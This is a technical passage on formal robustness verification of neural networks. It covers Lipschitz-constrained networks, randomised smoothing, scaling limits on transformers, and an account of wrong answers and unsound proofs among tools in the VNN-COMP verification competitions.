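Fully sharded data parallelism stores the weights in pieces and reassembles each layer's matrix when it is needed. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39%. With branch and bound it saved no memory, because most of the memory goes to the tuned slopes, which the verifier stores separately for each neuron and subproblem. The 256×6 network has about 1.5 MB of weights but needed about 1.5 GB for slopes. The two-layer ViT from the competition needed 1,020 MB on each of the two processors, as much as on a single one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran the ViT for ten rounds and 78 subproblems. They report that the bounds matched those from one processor, but not whether the bounds proved the property.

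More memory would allow larger models and more subproblems at once, but it wouldn't tighten the bounds on attention. For example, CROWN's run on GPT-2's second layer fit on the hardware and finished, but it certified only 0.2% of the queries.

### The distance to deployed models

Companies rarely publish the size of their most capable models, but models used in research give a sense of scale. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which studies how to constrain the programs that language models write, used models with 0.6 billion to 236 billion parameters. The largest is about 1,900 times the size of GPT-2, and the strict proofs for GPT-2 go no further than the first layer's attention.

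The gap is wider for proofs about a whole model's answer. The 236-billion-parameter model is more than 50,000 times as large as BERT-tiny, which has about 4.4 million parameters. About 3.9 million of those are in the embedding table, which the verifier doesn't have to bound. Input length adds to the difference, since the GPT-2 certificates are for eight tokens and people routinely give deployed models thousands. The 80% listed for CROWN on BERT-tiny comes from α-CROWN, the version with tuned slopes, on a copy of the model with a slightly different activation function.

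### When a ball of embeddings stops describing text

For images, an L∞ ball is a reasonable description of small changes. At a radius of 1/255, every colour value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, and each combination is an image that a camera could save. For text embeddings, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest point that changing a token would reach. The original is therefore the only sentence in the ball, and every other point is a set of vectors that no text produces. The verified property is still exact, and it may matter if someone can tamper with the vectors directly, but it doesn't cover reworded sentences.

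A larger radius would reach other words, but not necessarily ones with similar meanings. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings, but a sentiment classifier should change its answer when one replaces the other.

To stay closer to meaning, Ladner and Althoff describe a set built from synonyms. For each token, they take the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, the smallest convex region containing them all, and they allow every combination across the sentence. The set still includes points between words, but it also includes the sentences of interest, those formed by substituting synonyms. Robustness over this set is also harder to prove. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym from WordNet, an English dictionary database, GPT-2 changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases. A verifier would have to report a counterexample in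 each of those cases, although some of the changes may be harmless, since a different word can call for a different continuation.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried something similar with sets built from five paraphrases of a sentence, which spread up to 3,500 times as far as their usual ball. With the ball, they had certified both attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer in every test. With the paraphrase sets, the certified share for the most attended token was 43 to 57% for one head and 0 to 57% for the other.

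All of these sets keep the number of tokens fixed. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that earlier work on transformers mainly covers changes to embeddings within a norm ball. Such a ball can represent word substitutions, but not an inserted or deleted word, which shifts every later token and changes the number of inputs. A text of 20 tokens has 21 places for an extra one, so with GPT-2's vocabulary there are about a million single insertions. One can run the model on each of them without a verifier. Two insertions give about a trillion combinations, which are too many to run and don't fit in a small ball.

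## Certificates for ImageNet-sized networks from Lipschitz bounds and random noise

The verifiers described so far compute bounds around one input at a time and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Nobody has made this work on an image classifier with a billion parameters, yet certificates of local robustness exist for classifiers of that size. Some researchers build the network so that its scores can't change quickly anywhere. Others classify thousands of copies of the input with random noise added and take a vote. Both methods avoid searching through cases and have produced results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually process at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 colour values.

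### A radius from one division

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. For a network's vector of scores $f$, with distances in L2, this means

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2\;\le\;L\,\|x'-x\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

Suppose the correct class leads by a margin $m$ at the input $x$. For a wrong class to catch up, the difference between the two scores has to fall by $m$. The shortest way to get there is for the correct score to drop by $m/2$ and the wrong one to rise by $m/2$, which moves the score vector by $\sqrt{(m/2)^2+(m/2)^2}=m/\sqrt2$. The scores can't move that far until the input has moved at least $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$, so the network is locally robust at every L2 radius below

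$$R=\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If a network with $L=1$ gives an image's correct class a score of 2.0 and the runner-up 1.2, the margin is 0.8 and the certified radius is 0.8/1.414, or about 0.57. Papers on Lipschitz networks commonly use a radius of 36/255, about 0.14, which needs a margin of only 0.2. A radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41, so this image would not get a certificate at that radius.

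*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that the check takes milliseconds per input, but also shows that rounding errors can make such certificates false.

The hard part is getting a small $L$. The standard bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and an affine layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. This bound can be very loose, as in the toy network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x,2x)$, so its constant is $\sqrt5$, and the last layer has weights 1 and −½, so its constant is $\sqrt{1.25}$. ReLU has a constant of 1, which makes the product 2.5, although $y$ is 0 everywhere and the true constant is therefore 0. If $y$ is the other class's score and the correct class has a fixed score of 0.2, the certified radius around $x=0$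 is 0.2/2.5 = 0.08 (only one score varies, so the $\sqrt2$ drops out). Interval arithmetic certifies a radius of 0.2 on the same problem.

### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

The looseness multiplies across the layers of a deep network. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is already 21. Scaling the weights down doesn't help by itself, because it also shrinks the margin. The layers should instead stretch nothing and shrink as little as possible. An orthogonal matrix does this exactly, since it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths.

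Deep image classifiers usually contain residual blocks, which compute $x+g(x)$ for a small network $g$. The obvious bound on such a block is 1 plus the constant of $g$, and it is tight only if $x$ and $g(x)$ can point in the same direction at the point of greatest stretch. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, avoided the problem by making $g$ a single convolution, which is linear. The whole block is then one linear map, and a standard iterative method estimates its constant. They called the architecture LiResNet. (The iteration approaches the true constant from below, as Murray points out, so stopping it too early would make the certified radii slightly too large.)

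*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices throughout. An ordinary training step would make a matrix non-orthogonal, so they instead multiply it by another orthogonal matrix, the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Exact matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but training steps are small, so the first few terms of the power series are usually enough. Once per pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

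The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Hu and his co-authors prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts, moving a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions. Removing the shifts lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt's activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU would also be 1-Lipschitz, but it turns every negative value into 0, which erases differences that could have contributed to the margin.

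Transformers don't fit this scheme because self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ over the whole input space. In 2023, Hu and colleagues tried several Lipschitz replacements for attention, and none came close to LiResNet's certified accuracy.

### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

LiResNet was the first network with deterministic robustness certificates on ImageNet, as far as its developers knew. The table compares it with BRONet, which Lai and colleagues published in 2025, and with LipNeXt.

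| Network | Parameters | L2 radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
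| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The 2023 paper reports 86 million parameters for LiResNet, while the LipNeXt comparison reports 51 million. The LipNeXt results for the two radii come from separately trained networks, so no single network has both 57.0% standard accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

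Each certificate takes one run of the network, one subtraction and one division. Certifying all 50,000 validation images with LiResNet took less than a minute, or about a millisecond per image. In Kaulen's study, α,β-CROWN ran for 1,000 seconds on each CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet query it left undecided.

Certified accuracy has grown more slowly than parameter counts. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, but its certified accuracy is only 0.5 percentage points above that of the BRONet trained on generated images. (LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet and might gain from them.) In a separate experiment on 400 of the 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues widened LipNeXt until it had about 16 times as many parameters, and certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. The number of classes matters about as much as size. At the same radius,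 the one-billion-parameter version reaches 30.0% with 400 classes but 21.1% with all 1,000, where each image has more wrong classes whose scores could exceed the correct one's.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, the base classifier, and defines a new one:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb P\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

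To evaluate $g$, one adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs $f$, repeats this many times, and takes the class that comes up most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ returns the top class with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an L2 distance of

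$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. With the same $\sigma$, the radius is about 0.64 for $p=0.9$ and 0.13 for $p=0.6$.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier $f$ that is consistent with $p$. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $\delta$. The vote for the top class falls fastest if $f$ switches class at a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the top class still has probability $\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\bigr)$ under this $f$, and at least that under any other $f$ with the same $p$. In the example, a move of length 1 leaves $\Phi(2.33-2)$, or about 63%, and the majority disappears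 at a length of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also show that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p$ alone.

The argument does not depend on the size or architecture of $f$, so $f$ can be a transformer. Random noise and Lipschitz bounds are closely related methods, because $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability under the noise is a $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz function of $x$ for any $f$. The noise sets this Lipschitz constant, which LipNeXt has to obtain by constraining its weights.

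### How many samples a certificate takes

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to count how often the network predicts that class. From the count they calculate a lower confidence bound, which they use as $p$. If the bound is not above ½, the procedure abstains. They set the confidence at 99.9%, so the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image. Each ImageNet image took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, as the base classifier.

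The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ samples agree, the lower bound on the top class's probability at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 10,000 samples this gives a maximum radius of $3.2\sigma$, and for 100,000 samples $3.8\sigma$. Reaching $5\sigma$ would take about 24 million samples. A larger $\sigma$ also raises the maximum radius, but the added noise makes the base classifier less accurate.

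Higher confidence, on the other hand, requires relatively few extra samples. The number of samples in the formula grows logarithmically as the permitted error rate falls, not exponentially as the LiResNet paper claims. When all the samples agree, 99.9999% confidence takes twice as many as 99.9% for the same radius. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to the confidence level. At 99.9%, certifying all 50,000 validation images could produce up to 50 false certificates on average. That may be too many for a security application, but a modest increase in computation would reduce the number to almost none.

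### Smoothed classifiers on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noisy images, because an ordinary one would do badly under so much noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) removed the need for this training. They used a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. For ImageNet, they used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model and a 305-million-parameter classifier, BEiT, and took 10,000 samples per image.

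More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a separate smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. The chosen noise level is guaranteed to stay the same within one radius and the predicted class within another, and the certified radius is the smaller of the two. The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet in percent, with standard accuracy in parentheses.

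| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, 2019 | 49 (67) | 37 (57) | 29 (57) | 19 (44) | 12 (44) |
| Diffusion model and BEiT, 2022 | 71.1 (82.8) | 54.3 (77.1) | 38.1 (77.1) | 29.5 (60.0) | 13.1 (60.0) |
| Noise level chosen per image, 2025 | 60.6 (74.0) | 48.0 (74.0) | 33.6 (74.0) | 17.0 (74.0) | – |

The first two rows use the best noise level for each radius, so they describe several classifiers, while the last row describes one. Choosing the noise per image doesn't beat a well-chosen fixed level at every radius. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the 2022 method with $\sigma=0.5$ certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, slightly more than their own method did at each. But it certified nothing at radius 2, which is beyond the limit of $3.2\sigma=1.6$.

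These percentages come from small samples, 500 images in 2019 and 1,000 in 2022, because certification is slow. With 500 images, a result of 37% has a margin of error of about four points.

Diffusion models can make certification much slower. One method that runs the model for many steps took 52 minutes to certify a single ImageNet image, according to Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained one network to both denoise and classify, and report that it needs 85 times less computation at inference than diffusion-based methods, with certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from following the noise through a linear approximation of the network. In the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), it certifies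 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. Such certificates need a bound on the approximation error before they can be treated as equivalent to sampled ones.

### Certifying the vote and certifying the network

A complete verifier decides whether a network is robust without changing it. A Lipschitz certificate also applies to the network that will run, but that network has to be built for certification. A smoothing certificate applies to $g$ and doesn't establish whether $f$ is robust. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, and note that modern classifiers often have almost no accuracy under attack at that radius.

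The toy network with the narrow spike illustrates the difference. It breaks the property $y\le0.2$ only in an interval of width 0.0016 around $x=0.3$. If we use it as the base classifier at $x=0$ with $\sigma=0.5$, the noise lands in that interval about 0.1% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.999 and the certified radius is about 1.5. This range includes $x=0.3$, where the original network gives the wrong answer. The certificate is still correct because it applies to the smoothed classifier, and the spike is too narrow to change that classifier's majority vote.

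Anyone who relies on the certificate must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the base classifier many times for every prediction. Predictions need fewer samples than certificates. With 100 samples, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet prediction and had an accuracy of 65%, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also cause abstentions inside the certified radius by perturbing an image until the vote is nearly tied.

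### Why the norm matters

Most complete verifiers' results on images use L∞, while the ImageNet results above use L2. Changing all $d$ colour values of an image by $\varepsilon$ gives an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, as in the earlier MNIST example, so an L2 certificate of radius $R$ covers an L∞ ball of radius $R/\sqrt d$. For ImageNet, $\sqrt d$ is 388, so a certificate at 36/255 covers L∞ changes of 0.09/255, less than a tenth of one brightness level. Even a certificate of radius 1 covers L∞ changes of less than 1/255.

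This conversion allows a rough comparison on CIFAR-10, where $\sqrt d$ is 55. The first and fourth rows of the table show results for Kaulen's networks, verified with α,β-CROWN.

| Method | Certified L2 radius | L∞ radius covered | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, complete verifier | – | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 108/255 | 1.9/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
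| Diffusion model and fine-tuned classifier | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| CNN-7, complete verifier | – | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Noise level chosen per image | 1.75 | 8.05/255 | 70.5% | 8.8% |

At about 2/255, smoothing matches the complete verifier's certified accuracy and has higher standard accuracy, though its classifier had the advantage of pretraining on millions of other images. At 8/255, smoothing falls far behind. Smoothed classifiers specialised for large radii may do better than the one in the last row.

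Several proofs from 2020 suggest that other noise distributions can do little better than Gaussian noise for L∞ robustness. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that for a broad class of distributions the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as it does with Gaussian noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) also finds Gaussian noise optimal in its dependence on dimension, up to constant factors. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that any distribution that guarantees L∞ robustness at radius $\varepsilon$ for every base classifier needs a standard deviation proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in almost every pixel, and in high dimensions that much noise obscures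 the image.

To cover an L∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet, an L2 certificate would need a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that would require noise with $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues had argued that dimension need not matter so much, because a larger version of the same image tolerates more noise. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so a classifier can average the noise away. If this fully offset the effect of dimension, L2 radii would grow in proportion to $\sqrt d$, which is seven times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. The 2022 method certifies 35.5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0 and 38.1% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, so at similar certified accuracy the radius grew by a factor of only about 1.5. ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, which probably hides part of the benefit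 of higher resolution.

### The accuracy given up

Computation may still limit verification, even though a two-billion-parameter network needs only one run per certificate, because the certified networks are less accurate. BEiT on its own classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly. Smoothing lowers this to between 82.8% and 60.0%, depending on the noise. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% at best, and 41.0% when trained for radius 1.

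Any robust classifier may have to lose some accuracy, but LipNeXt loses much more than it has to. At radius 1 it certifies 22.4% of images, while smoothing with BEiT certifies 54.3%. BEiT's extra training data explains part of this gap, but the ResNet-50 from 2019 reached 37% without extra data, so present Lipschitz networks fall short of what is already possible at this radius.

Larger networks alone are unlikely to close the gap. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1. At that rate, it would take about 25 more doublings to reach 54.3%, so substantial progress would have to come from better architectures, training methods or data.

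At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt classifies 57 of every 100 images correctly and certifies 41, leaving the robustness of the other 16 undecided. An attack could find counterexamples for some of them, but proving the rest robust would take tighter bounds or a search on a network with two billion parameters.

The same difficulty arises when someone already has an accurate classifier and wants to know whether it is robust. For BEiT, with its 88.6% accuracy, a Lipschitz bound would require training a different network, and smoothing would certify a different classifier. Cohen and colleagues wrote that it seems computationally infeasible to reason in detail about the decision boundaries of a large network, and they presented smoothing as a way around the problem. Smoothing avoids that computation, but it lowers accuracy and requires hundreds or thousands of network runs for each prediction.

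## When verifiers give wrong answers

Counts of solved instances are unreliable if some of the answers are wrong. In 2026, the organisers of VNN-COMP marked 1,135 answers as wrong, 955 of them from a single tool. They can't catch every kind of error. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the verifier's counterexample, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing to run, so a mistake is detected only if someone finds a counterexample.

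### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If it does, the organisers count the other tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues publish totals that combine these wrong proofs with reported violations that lack a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | SafeNLP 661, sixteen others 294 |
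| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP 54, three others 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shifts 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

David Shriver, who wrote Agate alone, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. The numbers mostly fit this explanation. Agate got no credit for a counterexample on any benchmark, and on SafeNLP it received 661 penalties, while other tools found 662 counterexamples. But at least 14 of its penalties are for properties that α,β-CROWN proved. If those proofs are correct, these properties have no counterexamples, so the bug may not explain all of Agate's penalties.

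NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 1,080 SafeNLP instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT got credit for 390 proofs, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties were for true properties. In the other 58 or more cases, the property was false, and NeuralSAT either reported a proof or gave a counterexample that failed the check. If it had returned "unknown" each time it was wrong, it would have scored about 140 more points and finished third instead of fourth.

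The counts of solved instances leave out answers that the organisers marked as wrong, but they include every reported proof that nobody refuted. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs near the promising ones, and reports a proof if the outputs it found stay within the permitted range. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound (the property could still be false). The organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs, including 115 on ACAS Xu. Other tools did prove those 115 properties, so they are true as far as anyone knows.

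### Networks with planted counterexamples

Testing verifiers on properties known to be false can catch false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) does this with 26 small networks trained to have hidden counterexamples. The networks have two classes and between 10 and 75 input dimensions, and the property is local robustness at an L∞ radius of 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, the researchers chose ten random inputs and planted a misclassified point near the edge of the ball around each one. They added ten inputs without a planted point so that developers can't assume every property is false.

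The training loss has two parts. One makes the wrong class score higher than the correct one at the planted point, but only by 0.01, because a larger margin made the point easier for attacks to find. The other uses adversarial training to make the network robust everywhere else. The two parts conflict, and training on a new attack point often undid the robustness at earlier ones, so the researchers trained on all the attack points from the last 300 passes.

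They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps each, and with a second suite of attacks. Of the 260 planted points, 206 remained hidden. The distance from these points to the nearest correctly classified input averaged 0.0003 and 0.0007 on the two networks where they measured it, so the misclassified regions around them are very thin, like the spike in the toy network.

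Any proof on these 206 instances is false. α,β-CROWN reported 10 false proofs when it split neurons and 7 when it split inputs, and NeuralSAT reported 10 and 4. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29. Its 2024 version and PyRAT reported none, but neither could load the transformers, which account for 20 of the 206 instances and 19 of the 2023 version's false proofs.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its mean, and the windows may overlap. The library's code was written for windows that don't overlap, so it gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

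Agreement between tools is a common reason to trust a result, but it is stronger evidence when the tools compute their bounds with separate code. Tools that share a library can make the same mistake, and SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench with two larger networks and 60 instances for the 2026 competition. SuperSimple's gradient attack found no counterexamples there, but α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, so a thorough search can find counterexamples hidden from a standard attack. α,β-CROWN's only recorded wrong answer in the regular track was on this benchmark.

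All the recorded errors of α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple were on SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, the two benchmarks designed to test whether verifiers are correct. The networks in these benchmarks are unusual and may cause more errors than ordinary ones. But some false proofs on the other benchmarks probably also went unnoticed, because nobody knew the right answers.

### ACT's 200 proofs on vision transformers

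ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of the ViT benchmark. α,β-CROWN reported 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. No tool reported a counterexample, which is unsurprising because the proposers had removed the images on which an attack with 1,000 starting points succeeded. They warn that this filtering may prevent the benchmark from revealing unsound verifiers. Under the rules, a reported proof is accepted until someone produces a counterexample, so ACT received the full score even though the competition could neither confirm nor refute its result.

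A strong attack failed on every one of these images, so most or all of the 200 properties may well be true. A program that reported a proof every time without analyzing the network could have got the same score. Correct answers alone therefore can't show whether ACT's bounds are valid.

In 2023, Marabou also reported proofs for the whole ViT benchmark. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. The same version of Marabou produced the 19 false proofs on the SoundnessBench transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the specific cause remains unknown. ACT is a different program, so Marabou's errors are not evidence against ACT's result, but they are a reason to check it.

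ACT's other results don't settle the question either. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, which makes its large lead on transformers surprising, though its method may suit attention better than convolutions. On the distribution-shift benchmark, ACT was wrong on seven of the eight false properties, but the totals don't show whether it reported proofs or gave invalid counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, at least two of its three penalties were for reporting violations it could not substantiate.

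ACT also has a safeguard that runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values fall within its computed bounds. This catches a wrong bound only if a sample violates it. Running ACT on the 20 transformer instances from SoundnessBench would be a better test. Any proof it reported there would reveal a bug, and reporting none would make its ViT result more credible.

Without ACT's ViT result, which is in doubt, α,β-CROWN's total would rise from 2,344 to 2,382.5 points, but the ranking would not change.

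### Rounding and the validity of counterexamples

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the network as run on a computer. Most proofs assume real arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating point, which stores a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.01. Processors may add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

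In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told the competition's participants that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but failed on another. The organisers decided to score the results twice, first requiring an exact violation and then allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. Kaulen and colleagues give the number of wrong answers under each rule.

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance $10^{-6}$ |
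|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The tolerance turned 433 credited proofs into wrong answers, although only fifth and sixth place changed hands. SobolBox accounts for 382 of the 433.

A tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 0.0000005. The margin is positive, so the property is true. But with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the point with that margin passes as a counterexample. Some of the 51 proofs that the other four tools lost in 2025 may therefore have been correct.

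The organisers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now lie inside the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program, on an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any reported proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that produced the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

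In a borderline case, two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points. This protects tools from penalties for small rounding differences, but the number of solved instances may include a few wrong answers. The reference run is also a floating-point computation, so the result near the boundary depends on the organisers' choice of software.

### False certificates from a correct certifier

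The borderline cases in the competition involve tiny margins, so they leave open whether rounding matters in practice. Murray tested this on Lipschitz certificates. He used a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose developers had formally verified its code, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

He first searched for any certified input whose certified ball contained a point that the network classified differently. He found 30 such input-point pairs for each of three image classifiers, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. When he ran the networks in a 16-bit format, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii the networks were designed for, he found no false certificate for any test image.

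The result changed when Murray let an adversary choose the weights. He added 1,000,000 to the constant term of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel it. The two changes cancel almost exactly in real arithmetic, but in floating point, rounding loses small differences between the large numbers, as in the sum above, and the errors remain after the cancellation. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found that at least 24 of those certificates were false. On similarly altered networks for clothing images and CIFAR-10, he refuted 204 and 370 certificates.

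A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant $L$ of the real-arithmetic network and requires a larger margin:

$$m(x)>L\varepsilon+D.$$

$L$ is a bound on how fast the margin can change with the input, and $D$ is a bound on how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere in the ball. The check is still fast, and it certifies only slightly fewer images on most of the tested models, though the drop is larger on CIFAR-10.

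Other verifiers can lose many more certificates when they account for rounding. ERAN, another public tool that does so, lost most of its certificates on most of Murray's models when it ran in the 32-bit format on a graphics processor, because its allowance for rounding was so large. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating point on ordinary processors, but in the 2026 competition it ran on a machine with a graphics processor. So a verifier's fastest settings may not give the strongest guarantee.

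### Proofs that another program can check

Many of these problems would disappear if verifiers had to produce proofs that a separate, much simpler program could check, just as anyone can check a counterexample by running the network. Zhou and colleagues describe one such method, which Isac, Barrett and colleagues published in 2022, but it works with only one verifier. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer have since written about generating and checking such proofs. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT.

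The toy network shows what a checkable proof can look like. Call the outputs of its two ReLUs $a$ and $b$, so that $y=a-\tfrac12 b$. To prove $y\le0.2$, the verifier splits at $x=0$. In the half where both ReLUs are on, the network is described by three equations:

$$y-a+\tfrac12 b=0,\qquad a-x=0,\qquad b-2x=0.$$

Multiplying the equations by 1, 1 and −½ and adding them cancels everything except $y$. This leaves $y=0$, which contradicts the assumption that $y$ exceeds 0.2. In the other half, the last two equations become $a=0$ and $b=0$, and the same three multipliers also produce a contradiction. The whole proof consists of the split and three numbers for each half. The checker has to confirm that the two halves cover every permitted input, that the ReLU states are right in each half, and that the sums are correct.

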